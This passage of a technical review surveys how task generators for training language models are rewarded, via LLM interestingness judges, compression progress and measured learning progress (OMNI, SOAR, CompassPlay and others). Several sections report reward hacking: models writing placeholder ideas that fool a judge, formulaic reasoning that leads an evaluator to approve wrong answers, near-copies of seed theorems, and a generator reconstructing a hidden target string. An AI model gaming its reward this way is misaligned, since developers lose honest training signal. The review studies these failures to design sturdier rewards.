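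Designers have tried two main ways to make interestingness a target. One is to have a language model judge it, because these models are trained on human writing, which includes a great deal about what people find interesting or dull. The other is to define it mathematically, in terms of what a learner can still learn.

### Asking a language model

Zhang and colleagues use a language model as the judge in OMNI. They call a task interesting if it is, roughly, worthwhile to learn and sufficiently new. The first version of OMNI chooses from a fixed list of tasks:

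1. The system regularly tests the agent and gives more practice on tasks whose success rate has recently changed.
2. A language model reads a description of the environment, the tasks the agent already does well and some example judgements. It then predicts which of the other tasks people would find interesting.
3. The system multiplies the practice weight of every boring task by 0.001.

The main experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues kept 15 useful tasks, such as collecting wood, and added 90 trivial variants, such as collecting two to ten pieces of wood. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. If the agent made equal learning progress on all 105 feasible tasks, step 1 alone would devote 86% of practice to trivial variants. With a judge that made no mistakes, step 3 would reduce this to 0.6%.

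The table gives medians over ten runs, counting a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

| How the system chose tasks | Feasible tasks learned (of 105) | Useful tasks learned (of 15) | Average success on useful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| Learning progress and judge | 82 | 14 | 78% |

The judge, GPT-3, did almost as well as an "oracle" that supplied the intended labels. The agent even learned more of the trivial variants while rarely practising them, probably because collecting wood five times takes little more skill than collecting it once.

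In two further experiments, the trivial tasks were combinations of tasks, such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe, or synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". OMNI again clearly beat learning progress alone. The synonyms are a simple case of the reworded copies that R-Zero's penalty misses.

These judgements were easy, however, because Zhang and colleagues decided which tasks were boring and produced each kind by a simple rule. The results show that a language model can recognise obvious padding, but provide less evidence about whether it can choose well among tasks that all look worthwhile.

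In a second version, GPT-4 invented tasks for an agent in a simulated kitchen and wrote conditions for checking success. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 when the system generated tasks at random and chose among them by learning progress. But the random tasks could require up to ten steps in sequence, and most were too hard. GPT-4 was prompted for learnable tasks as well as interesting ones, so much of the gain may have come from easier tasks. Asking GPT-4 only for learnable tasks would separate the effect of easier tasks from that of interestingness.

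### From task lists to environment code

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) has the language model write the environment too. The model reads a few similar tasks from an archive, including some the agent failed, and describes a new one. With a second prompt, it turns the description into Python code for a physics simulator, including the reward function. With a third, it compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new. A simulated robot then trains on the tasks that remain.

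The last check compensates for the short context windows of the language models then available. The first prompt could include only part of the archive, so the model might otherwise repeat an archived task that the prompt left out.

The approach has spread since GPT-3 and GPT-4. According to *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026), a language model now usually judges how interesting something is, including in systems that propose research ideas and mathematical conjectures.

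### Selecting tasks and rewarding them

Citing Goodhart's law, Zhang and colleagues warn that their judge's ratings might stop indicating what is interesting if developers fine-tuned a generator to produce tasks the judge rates as interesting. They suggest correcting the judge with new human ratings as often as necessary, but don't test this.

The pressure depends on how the system uses the judge. Suppose a judge approves every useful task but also 5% of pointless ones. In Crafter, it would wrongly approve four or five of the 90 trivial variants, and these would make up about 23% of the approved tasks. This error is substantial but can't grow, because the list of tasks doesn't change in response to the judge.

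A generator with frozen weights doesn't learn from the judge, so the share of pointless tasks that the judge approves should stay roughly the same. OMNI-EPIC uses a frozen generator, but approved tasks enter its archive and can become examples in later prompts, so one mistaken approval can influence later tasks.

A generator trained on the judge's approval gets the same reward for a pointless task that the judge approves as for a useful one, so training can make tasks of that kind more common until they fill the curriculum. The judge's 5% error rate was measured on the old mix of tasks and is a poor guide to its error rate on the new one.

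### How well judges and formulas match mathematicians

A judge's score is a proxy even before anyone trains a model to maximize it. Gangloff tested how well such scores match human choices by comparing them with the theorems mathematicians single out in Mathlib, the main Lean mathematics library. Contributors mark some theorems as the main results of a file, curators put some on lists of important theorems, and the community gives some a name.

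The judge, a 2024 language model called Qwen2.5-32B, rated each theorem from 0 for a routine lemma to 9 for a famous landmark. Gangloff also fitted a formula to 15 measurements of each theorem, such as the lengths of its statement and proof. The table shows how often each method ranked a singled-out theorem above another from the same area of mathematics. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
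|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length divided by statement length | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Judge, shown only the statement | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Formula with 15 measurements | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Formula and judge together | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The first row is essentially the elegance score that STP uses to filter its theorems. The score is informative but misses a lot. Gangloff points out that a routine calculation can need a long proof, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines.

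The judge did slightly better on papers posted after its release than on older ones, so memorization alone doesn't explain its performance. But it had an advantage on curated lists, which Gangloff attributes to its familiarity with results that are taught and listed as landmarks. A generator trained on this judge's ratings could therefore earn high scores by restating famous theorems.

The formula would be open to different exploits because it favours theorems with long proofs that rest on a deep chain of earlier results from several areas. Those features are signs of substance in theorems that people chose to write, but a generator could add them on purpose, for example by writing statements that need long, routine calculations. Gangloff didn't train a generator on either score.

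Generators often write variants of existing tasks, so Gangloff's test on close variants is especially relevant. For each of 1,467 singled-out theorems, a language model wrote duller versions, such as special cases and weaker statements. Gangloff kept the versions that a prover could prove, then tested whether each method could pick the original.

With trivial variants removed, the formula picked the original in 62% of groups and the judge in 45%, while guessing would have picked it in 26%. But the formula's success came mostly from measuring how predictable a theorem was from the preceding text in its file. People write that text to lead up to the theorem they kept, so it reveals which one is the original. Without this measure, and with trivial variants included, the formula scored 33%, the judge 34% and guessing 21%.

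Even the formula's remaining advantage seemed to come from patterns in how the model wrote the variants. Gangloff refitted the formula without special cases and without the measurements that most directly revealed how a variant had been made. On special cases, the refitted formula ranked the original higher only 16% of the time.

Gangloff cites *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025), which similarly found that language models don't reliably match people's judgements of how interesting mathematics problems are. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model write programs that score mathematical concepts, and keeps the programs that lead an agent to discover more concepts. Gangloff objects that this still relies on one criterion. A program could presumably meet that criterion by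 steering the agent towards many trivial concepts.

Even a judge that matched mathematicians perfectly wouldn't guarantee good training tasks. Gangloff gave DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the starting model for Bailey and colleagues' solver, 32 attempts at each of about 8,500 theorems. It proved 38.1% of the randomly chosen theorems at least once, but only 8.2% of the singled-out ones. A generator rewarded only for interestingness could therefore move towards theorems that the solver can't prove. OMNI avoids this by combining the judge with a measure of learning progress.

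### Generators trained on a judge's score

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a task generator on an interestingness judge and checks whether the generator learns to exploit the judge. In Bailey and colleagues' Lean experiments, a model judge called the Guide rewarded a task generator, but it rated relevance and tidiness, not interest.

The closest example of a generator exploiting a judge comes from research idea generation. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to propose ideas in answer to research questions taken from published papers. The model received a reward of 1 if a judge decided its idea matched the real paper's abstract and 0 otherwise.

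With early versions of the judge, the model learned to write ideas that were very long, vague, or specific but irrelevant. It also learned to write a placeholder, such as "... the answer part ...", instead of an idea. The judge had the question and the real abstract, so it filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning, found that this matched the abstract and gave the full reward.

Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty prompting strategies before settling on a judge in which two models debate each idea and a third decides. They tested each change on 177 ideas labelled by experts. The share of rewarded ideas that deserved the reward rose from 85% with a single judge to 100%. But they chose the final design using the same 177 ideas, and training can produce exploits that aren't in that set. Even if the judge had correctly rewarded all 177, a judge with a true error rate of 1.7% would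 get a perfect result about 5% of the time.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a solver whose reward depended on a language model evaluator's answers to questions about each solution. The solver's accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. It had learned to write formulaic reasoning that led the evaluator to answer "Yes" about wrong solutions.

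Including known correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented this collapse. Judgments of interestingness have no known correct answers, but developers could perhaps instead use a small set of tasks whose value they had measured by training a solver on them.

In *KnowRL* (2025), a model exploited its reward by changing the tasks it wrote. The reward depended on agreement among the model's own judgements, including agreement that a task was infeasible. Spot checks showed that the model had begun to write overly simple or overly complex tasks, with wording that made agreement more likely. For example, a text model's judgements can easily agree that a request to generate an image is infeasible. The researchers responded by filtering out such keywords, near-duplicates and badly formed text. Although the reward measured agreement rather than interestingness, the case shows that a generator can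 learn which wording a model-based reward favours.

### Compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory of compression progress defines interestingness without a judge. It measures how much a learner can shorten its description of everything it has seen. If M is the learner's model and D is its data, the total length in bits is

L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the length of the model and L(D | M) is the length of the data when encoded with the model's help. Compression progress is the reduction in this total after learning.

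A learner makes no progress on pure noise. A record of 1,000 fair coin tosses takes about 1,000 bits, and no pattern can shorten it. The learner could memorise the tosses, but L(M) would then grow by about as much as L(D | M) shrank. Counting the model's length therefore prevents the distortion that memorised noise can cause in Liu and colleagues' measure.

The learner makes no progress on familiar data either. When it first notices the pattern in a sequence of 1,000 alternating zeros and ones, it might compress the sequence from 1,000 bits to 20, a gain of 980 bits. It would compress a second such sequence just as well from the start, so there would be no further gain.

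A pattern can be learnable without being useful. A generator could invent a new dictionary of meaningless words each round and use every entry many times. If an entry takes 20 bits to store and saves 10 bits each time it appears, using it 50 times saves 480 bits overall. A dictionary of 100 such entries would save 48,000 bits each round.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, distinguish new data that only has internal patterns from new data that also helps shorten the description of what the learner already knows. In their view, helping to shorten that description is what makes data interesting in context. The dictionary has only internal patterns, but it would still count because they analyse progress on the old and new data together.

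Their main addition is to make the measure forward-looking, because a generator has to choose tasks before the learner works on them, and compression progress is known only afterward. A model could learn to predict this progress, but the correct prediction changes as the learner improves, each example used to train the predictor may require a full training run of the learner, and it is hard to tell which data caused an improvement.

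Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether past progress predicts future progress. For a string x, let Kʳ(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x within r steps. As r grows, this length can fall suddenly when a shorter but slower program becomes available. They prove that the chance of another fall shrinks exponentially with the gap since the last one. Experiments with three simple systems capable of any computation supported the result.

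This suggests that a task generator should give up on material that has produced nothing new for a long time, but the theorem concerns longer and longer computation on a fixed string, not an agent whose skills grow through other tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to handle delicate objects but has never managed to peel an egg. A rule that drops tasks without recent progress would abandon egg peeling, while a language model might predict that the agent could soon learn it.

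Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that language-model judges have worked in practice but doubt that they will generalise. What helps a person learn may not help a machine, and a language model has no direct access to what it could learn next.

### Novel and learnable for a particular observer

Hughes and colleagues make the learner an explicit part of their definition of open-endedness. A system is open-ended for an observer if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The two conditions are:

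- **Novelty:** for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Some later item in the sequence is always harder to predict from what the observer knows now, but each future item becomes easier to predict as the observer sees more of the sequence.

A television showing one kind of static stops being novel once the observer has learned how the static is distributed. If the television keeps switching to unrelated kinds of static, it stays novel but isn't learnable, because the earlier kinds don't help the observer predict the next. A series of unrelated invented dictionaries isn't learnable for the same reason, even though the observer can make compression progress on each one.

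Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that keeps designing new aircraft. A mouse might find the designs novel but couldn't learn from them. An alien with vast knowledge of aircraft could understand them but might find nothing new. An engineering student could find them both novel and learnable, so the system is open-ended for the student but not for the mouse or the alien.

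The observer's loss function (how it measures error) matters as much as its ability. In the earlier pair of questions about farm animals and parked vehicles, the second is new under a loss that counts every word but not under one that considers only the equations. Hughes and colleagues say that the choice of loss represents what the observer finds interesting, so their definition depends on someone first deciding what is worth learning. They require the loss to be fixed without knowledge of the system, because otherwise an observer could ignore the system's output and substitute something that met both conditions.

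Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers because they want systems to produce things that people value. A developer could instead choose the solver as the observer, which would favour tasks that the solver can learn from even if people see no point in them. The solver's judgement could then also change if its memory filled up. Hughes and colleagues describe a person reading ever more complex Wikipedia articles who eventually forgets the earlier ones and can no longer follow the later ones, so the sequence stops being learnable for that reader.

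## Rewarding measured learning progress

Difficulty, novelty and interestingness are all proxies for the solver's improvement. Developers could instead measure that improvement directly and reward the generator for it. Of the four example tasks from earlier, only the frontier task would then receive any reward on average. But developers still have to choose which problems to measure improvement on, and a generator can learn to exploit that choice.

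### From curiosity to curricula

The idea of rewarding learning progress comes from research on artificial curiosity, including work by Schmidhuber in 1991 and *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007). *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) applied it to curricula. Its teacher picks from a fixed list of subtasks and favours those on which the student's score is changing fastest. The teacher measures progress on every subtask because scores on the final task alone give it no feedback while the student always fails. In Minecraft, an agent that practised only the final maze learned nothing, while one with this teacher learned to solve it.

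A generator rewarded for the change in a solver's score can't earn more by letting the solver forget a skill and relearn it. If the score goes from 0.2 to 0.6, falls back to 0.2 and rises to 0.6 again, the changes add up to 0.4, the same as for a single rise. For the same reason, *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) can add the change in performance to a teacher's existing reward without altering which teaching policy is best.

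Matiisen and colleagues chose subtasks by the absolute size of the change in the student's performance, so that the student would return to skills it was losing. This improved almost all their algorithms on an addition task. Rewarding a trained generator this way would be risky, because it would earn reward both when the student forgot a skill and when the student relearned it. It would also earn reward from sampling noise, because the measured success rate on a coin-flip task goes up or down by chance.

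### Training copies of the solver

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, reward a generator for the solver's progress on problems it can't yet solve. They collected mathematics problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, failed in all of 128 attempts, and put half aside for the final test. In their system, SOAR, the generator and the solver both start as copies of that model. One step goes as follows:

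1. The generator writes 256 questions with answers, which the system divides into four groups of 64. Nothing checks the answers.
2. Four copies of the solver train separately on each group for ten short steps of reinforcement learning.
3. Each copy attempts 64 of the hard problems. The group's reward is the average accuracy of its four copies minus the solver's accuracy before this training.
4. Every question in the group earns that reward, and the system normally discards the copies. When the average reward over three steps exceeds one percentage point, a trained copy becomes the new solver.

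The generator's prompt never includes the hard problems, so the reward is its only information about them.

For comparison, the researchers trained other generators with the solve-rate reward from Absolute Zero. They then trained new solvers on the hard training problems plus 128 questions from each trained generator. The table shows the share of held-out hard problems that these solvers got right at least once in 32 attempts. HARP and OlympiadBench are collections of competition problems.

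| Extra training questions | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| From solve-rate generators | 14.1% | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| From SOAR generators trained on MATH | 19.1% | not reported | 9.0% |
| From SOAR generators trained on HARP | not reported | 11.2% | 11.1% |
| 6,750 human-written MATH problems | 22.0% | 16.2% | 13.1% |

On MATH, SOAR's questions provided about three quarters of the benefit of the human-written ones, but the problems remained very hard. The solver succeeded on only 1.6% of single attempts.

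The solve-rate generators were also less reliable. One of the three produced questions from which solvers learned little or nothing. Sundaram and colleagues estimated the number of distinct concepts in each set of 128 questions using the Vendi score, a measure of variety. The estimate was about 35 for the untrained model, 32 to 35 for SOAR's generators and 11 for the solve-rate generators.

SOAR's shared reward may help preserve variety. Sixty-four versions of one question should teach a solver less than 64 different questions, so a repetitive group should earn less. A solve-rate reward doesn't have this effect because it scores each question separately.

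### Well-posed questions with wrong answers

Sundaram and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether the generated questions were well-posed (complete and solvable) and whether the supplied answers were correct.

| Generator | Well-posed | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.6% | 23.2% |
| Solve-rate reward | 63.5% | 55.5% |
| SOAR | 70.0% | 36.5% |

SOAR's questions helped solvers more, even though most came with wrong answers. The researchers conclude that well-posed questions matter more than correct answers for a solver that is stuck. The solve-rate reward favours correct answers because a solver rarely matches a wrong one, and a question with no matches earns nothing.

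This comparison is only indirect evidence, because the generators also differed in other ways. For example, of the questions that SOAR saved whenever it replaced the solver, 64.6% were well-posed, hardly more than among the solve-rate generators' questions. Yet solvers trained on the saved questions did better on all three sets of problems. Variety may therefore explain more of SOAR's advantage than well-posedness does. Correcting the answers without changing the questions would better test the role of answers. In a similar experiment on well-posedness, repairing R-Zero's invalid questions clearly improved the solver.

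### The cost and noise of measuring progress

SOAR trains 16 copies of the solver at every step, or 3,200 over a full run of 200 steps. Each run occupied 32 high-end GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, although the model has only 3 billion parameters. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (2017) had already used substitutes for progress that need less compute, because measuring how a training example affects the target usually either takes too much compute or is impossible.

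The measurement is also noisy. Suppose each trained copy has a 2% chance of solving each of the 64 hard problems, independently of the others. Its measured accuracy then has a standard deviation of about 1.75 percentage points. Averaging four copies reduces this to about 0.9 points, still nearly as large as the one-point gain that leads SOAR to replace the solver. If one group would truly raise accuracy to 2% and another to 3%, the worse group would score higher about a fifth of the time.

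The reward also doesn't show which questions in a group were useful, because every question in the group receives the same amount. A coin-flip question gets as much as the best question in its group, and a good question gets nothing if its group is useless. Over many steps, useless questions should tend to receive less reward, but each one has only a small effect on its group's result.

*CompassPlay* reports this problem in its own version of SOAR for coding tasks. At each step, 256 tasks received only two to four distinct reward values. Twenty steps took 109 GPU-hours, and the solver finished below its starting accuracy in both coding and mathematics. The result comes from a single run of a version that differed from the original in five ways, so it is weak evidence about SOAR itself.

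### Estimating progress from gradients

*CompassPlay* estimates the gain from each task without training any copies. Let θ be the solver's weights and L(θ) its loss on the correct solutions to a set of reference problems. The loss is low when the solver gives those solutions a high probability. Two gradients matter here:

- g_ref is the gradient of L, the direction in which changing the weights would raise the reference loss fastest.
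- g is the gradient of the solver's loss on a verified solution to the new task.

A small training step on the new task changes the weights from θ to θ − ηg, where η is the size of the step. For any small change δ in the weights, the reference loss changes by approximately the inner product ⟨g_ref, δ⟩, which multiplies the matching components of the two vectors and adds up the results. Substituting δ = −ηg gives

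L(θ) − L(θ − ηg) ≈ η⟨g, g_ref⟩.

The left side is the improvement on the reference problems from training on the task. It is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. The error in this approximation shrinks with η².

The inner product also grows with the length of g, so a generator could raise it by writing tasks with larger gradients that are no better aimed. CompassPlay therefore rewards the cosine of the angle between the gradients,

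cos(g, g_ref) = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖),

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. Suppose the solver had only two weights and g_ref were (1, 0). A task with gradient (1, 0) has an inner product of 1 and a cosine of 1. A task with gradient (3, 4) has an inner product of 3 but a cosine of 0.6, because its step is five times as long and goes further sideways than forwards. The cosine in effect measures improvement per unit of distance that the weights move.

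*CompassPlay* compared the cosine with the inner product in one run of each, using a different and more computationally demanding type of gradient than in its main experiments. The cosine finished 2.3 points ahead in coding and 3.0 ahead in mathematics, although the inner product led in mathematics for most of training. *Optimsyn* (2026) uses a related estimate of training influence to reward a model that writes rubrics, which another model uses to produce questions and answers.

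The cosine also scores each task separately, so it lacks this benefit of SOAR's group reward. It depends on a single imagined step of imitating a correct solution, whereas the solver learns by reinforcement over many steps.

### Results in coding

The main coding experiment used Absolute Zero's training loop and a 7-billion-parameter coding model. The reference was a fixed set of 32 MATH problems with worked solutions, which never appeared in the generator's prompt. As in Absolute Zero, a task could earn the reward only if the solver succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. The table shows average accuracy over the last quarter of training, from three runs with each reward.

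| Generator's reward | Three coding benchmarks | Five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Absolute Zero's, 1−s | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| CompassPlay's cosine | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The cosine reward did better on all eight benchmarks. Its 1.5-point lead in coding is large compared with the variation between runs. The lead in mathematics is less certain, because accuracy across the three CompassPlay runs had a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

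*CompassPlay* calls the mathematics benchmarks out-of-domain because the solver trained only on coding tasks. But the generator was rewarded for tasks expected to help with MATH problems, and one of the five benchmarks consists of other MATH problems. Absolute Zero's reward used no such information. Repeating the experiment with unrelated reference problems would show how much of the gain came from using MATH problems in the reward.

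Calculating the gradients made each step about a third slower. CompassPlay was behind in both coding and mathematics when each method had used 40 GPU-hours, but at 69 GPU-hours it led by 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

### Copying the reference in Lean

For theorem proving, *CompassPlay* used Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 target theorems but no outside collection of proofs. It used the solver's own proof of the seed theorem as the reference. The seed was an already proved theorem that the generator had to use to write a new one, so the generator's prompt contained the theorem that determined its reward.

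If the generator repeats the seed and the solver proves it in the same way, the two gradients are identical and the cosine is 1, its maximum. The generator learned to nearly repeat its seeds. An audit at iteration 39 found that 77.5% of the eligible new theorems were identical to their seeds apart from spacing and the names of theorems and variables, compared with 0.3% under the reward 1−s. By iteration 75, the share of near-copies under the cosine reward had reached 96%. A near-copy is a theorem whose overlap with the seed, J, exceeds 0.8, where J is the number of tokens the two statements share divided by the number that appear in either.

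The mistake was to measure progress on something that the solver could already prove and the generator could copy. The gradient estimate wasn't at fault, because practising a theorem is a good way to improve at it.

Sundaram and colleagues had noticed similar behaviour in early experiments with SOAR. When they put example questions in the prompt, the generator often ended up copying them, so they took the examples out. CompassPlay kept the seed in the prompt and multiplied the reward by a novelty factor:

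cos(g, g_ref) × (1 − J).

An exact copy has J = 1 and gets zero reward. With this reward, near-copies stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 to 150. The next table compares the full reward with each of its parts. The last column gives the average lead over the reward 1−s, in target theorems proved, between iterations 15 and 115.

| Generator's reward | Near-copies at iteration 115 | Lead in theorems proved |
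|---|---|---|
| Alignment only | 71% | +3.1 |
| Novelty only | 0% | −7.9 |
| Alignment and novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

Novelty alone prevented copying, but the solver proved fewer targets than with 1−s. Alignment seems to have added the relevance that novelty lacked. Surprisingly, alignment alone did no worse than 1−s despite the copying. This may be because eligible theorems were ones the solver proved only some of the time, so it could still benefit from practising them again.

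These differences are small, and with one run per version, chance could account for any of them. By iteration 150, the solver had proved 2,031 targets with the combined reward and 2,010 with 1−s. The paper emphasises that the solver needed 40% fewer GPU-hours to reach 2,010 with the combined reward. It reached that number by iteration 93, however, and proved only 21 more targets in the next 57 iterations. When progress is that slow, a small lead in targets proved produces a large saving in GPU-hours.

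The novelty factor could also be gamed, because J compares only the wording of the statements. Suppose a generator copies a seed and adds irrelevant premises that double the number of distinct tokens. J falls to 0.5. If the solver ignores the premises and gives the same proof, the cosine might stay close to 1, and the reward would then be about 0.5. A real variation with a cosine of 0.3 and a J of 0.4 would get only 0.18. The audit checked for renamed copies but not for this kind of padding. At iteration 40, only 1.0% of the theorems were pure renamings.

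### Fitting a target the generator never sees

Keeping the reference out of the prompt removes the easiest way to copy it, but the reward still carries information about it. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how much a generator can learn from such a reward in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*. Their generator paraphrases Wikipedia articles, and a second model trains on the paraphrases. The reward for each paraphrase depends on how much a chosen measurement of the second model would improve if that paraphrase had slightly more weight in training.

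In one experiment, the reward measured how well the second model predicted a random string of 32 characters. The generator learned to write out the whole string, even though the string appeared nowhere in its prompts or initial outputs. Presumably, paraphrases that happened to contain fragments of the string received slightly higher rewards, and training built on those fragments. In another experiment, the reward measured the second model's performance on text in German, Spanish, French or Italian, and the generator began to paraphrase in the right language without being told to translate.

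Inspecting the generated text may not reveal this kind of fitting. Thrush and colleagues also trained a generator whose paraphrases changed a small block of the second model's weights so that the signs of the changes formed a picture of the number 67. The paraphrases still looked ordinary.

A more accurate reward may be easier to exploit in this way. The generator learned the random string only when the reward accounted for Adam, the optimisation method most often used to train language models. With plain gradient descent and a single training step, the reward reduces to the inner product that CompassPlay starts from, and the generator learned no part of the string. But this cruder reward was also worse at legitimate targets, as it did not reliably teach the generator the right language.

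A task generator has less freedom than a generator of arbitrary text, because its tasks must pass a validity check and the solver must solve some of them. A set of varied problems is also much harder to reconstruct than one short string. Neither SOAR nor CompassPlay's coding experiment reports that the generator reproduced hidden reference problems. The string experiment shows only that keeping these problems out of the prompt doesn't guarantee that the generator won't reproduce them.

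### What a held-out test can catch

Developers can also keep a second set of problems out of the reward. Sundaram and colleagues rewarded the generator on one half of the hard problems and tested solvers on the other. If the generator had only rewritten problems from the first half, solvers would have improved much more on that half than on the second. The gains on the second half can't come from memorised answers unless the two halves contain near-duplicates.

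This protection lasts only while the test results don't influence the generator. If developers repeatedly use the second half to choose between reward formulas or decide when to stop, they are selecting generators that suit that half.

A random split also leaves both halves testing the same skills, so a generator whose questions help only with those skills will do well on both. The OlympiadBench results suggest this may have happened to some extent. Questions from the generators trained on MATH beat the solve-rate generators' questions by 5 points on MATH, but the two did equally well on OlympiadBench. The generators trained on HARP kept a 2-point lead there. The standard deviations were 3 to 5 points, so these comparisons are uncertain.

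Neither system penalizes a task for harming skills outside the reference. If a task improves the solver's algebra but worsens its geometry, and the reference contains only algebra, the generator earns the full reward. A question that introduces a concept the solver will need much later might also earn nothing under either system, because SOAR measures progress after ten training steps and CompassPlay estimates the effect of just one.

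Adding more kinds of problem to the reference would make it harder for a task generator to serve only a few skills. But if the 64 problems that SOAR tests at each step covered 16 skills, each skill would have only four problems, and a single lucky answer would raise its measured accuracy by 25 percentage points. Developers would need many more test problems to see which skills had improved, and SOAR would have to test every copy of the solver on all of them.

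## Training the generator less or tying it to real data

Better measurements of learning progress make a generator's score harder to game. Developers can also keep the same score and optimise the generator less, so that it is less likely to learn to exploit the score's flaws. Or they can limit what the generator writes about by giving it real documents, code or problems to work from.

### How much optimisation is too much

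A common way to limit optimisation is to penalise the generator for moving away from its untrained behaviour. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the untrained generator writes task x, and r(x) the task's score. Training then looks for the distribution of tasks q that maximises

average score − β × KL(q‖π₀),

where the KL divergence measures how far q is from π₀. A larger β means weaker optimisation. Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem,

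q(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 60% of an untrained generator's tasks are too easy and score 0, 39% are useful and score 0.5, and 1% are flawed and score 1. The formula gives these mixes:

| Optimisation | Too easy | Useful | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| β = 0.5 | 35% | 61% | 4% |
| β = 0.25 | 15% | 72% | 14% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.2% | 21% | 79% |

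Optimising the generator moderately mostly replaces easy tasks with useful ones, but optimising it strongly fills the curriculum with flawed tasks. The best β depends on how common the flawed tasks are and how highly they score, which developers usually don't know.

An untrained generator doesn't learn to game anything, but it also doesn't keep up with the solver. In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) measured how fast a generator falls behind by saving a copy of theirs at step 200 of training and testing later versions of the solver on its questions. By step 640, the solver's success rate had risen from 55% to 85%. If every question had the same success rate, the share of questions on which eight attempts all succeed or all fail would have risen from 1% to 27%, and those questions give GRPO no training signal.

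### Trained and untrained generators compared

In their Lean experiments, Bailey and colleagues tried a generator with frozen weights. The solver proved more targets than it did when trained without generated theorems, but fewer than it did with a trained generator. As the frozen generator's supply of useful theorems shrank, training became much like training on the targets alone. Running out of useful tasks did more harm in these runs than gaming did, since the solver did worse with the frozen generator than with one trained without the Guide, which wrote needlessly complicated theorems.

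The coding experiments in *CompassPlay* included a baseline that updated the weights using only the solver's reward. The generator's tasks still changed during training because the generator and solver share weights.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with OPT-Zero in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*. OPT-Zero's generator writes optimisation problems, such as planning a supply chain, and its solver has to turn each description into equations and code. The generator's reward depends on whether the problem is valid, whether its own code solves the problem, and how closely the problem's variables and constraints are connected.

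Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, tested R-Few, a version of R-Zero that also uses human-written problems.

| Experiment | Untrained generator | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| *CompassPlay*, coding, reward 1−s | 55.0 | 56.9 |
| *CompassPlay*, mathematics, reward 1−s | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| OPT-Zero, six optimisation benchmarks | 75.1 | 81.6 |
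| R-Few, five mathematics benchmarks | 68.0 | 71.0 |
| R-Few, four general benchmarks | 37.4 | 38.9 |

Training the generator usually helped, but by very different amounts. CompassPlay ran its baseline with an untrained generator only once. Three runs with the reward 1−s had standard deviations of 0.7 points in coding and 1.1 in mathematics, so the coding difference may be real, but the mathematics difference is well within the variation between runs. Differences on individual mathematics benchmarks were larger and went in both directions. The baseline was about 5 points ahead on the MATH-500 problem set and 6 points behind on the AMC23 contest problems. Leaving out the generator's reward barely reduced compute, from 71 GPU-hours to 70, because the baseline still had to write tasks, attempt them and measure solve rates.

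OPT-Zero gained the most. Its generator and solver share weights, so learning to write correct problems is also practice in modelling them. This practice probably explains a small part of the gain, because the solver reached just 76.7% when Jiang and colleagues rewarded the generator only for correct problems. In Wei and colleagues' bug-planting system, training the model only to plant bugs made it worse at fixing them.

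The R-Few paper reports a loss in mathematics of 1.9 points in its text but 3.0 in its table. In the same table, R-Zero, which used a trained generator and no human problems, averaged 67.6 on the same mathematics benchmarks. An untrained generator with human problems did about as well.

### Choosing among a frozen generator's questions

Deng and colleagues' method, DEO, adapts the questions to the solver without training the generator. One round goes as follows:

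1. A frozen language model writes 2,000 mathematics questions.
2. The solver answers each question several times. The score is highest when about half of the answers agree, with a penalty for repeated wording, as in R-Zero.
3. The frozen model proposes up to five rewrites of each question, one after another. A rewrite that scores at least as well replaces the question. One that scores lower by d replaces it with probability exp(−d/β).
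4. The solver trains on the questions with intermediate agreement, using its own majority answers as labels.

Step 3 is a simplified form of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The exact form would eventually draw questions from the distribution q given earlier, which is also the target distribution for a generator trained with a KL penalty.

The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks after three rounds. The version without rewriting skips step 3 but keeps the agreement filter.

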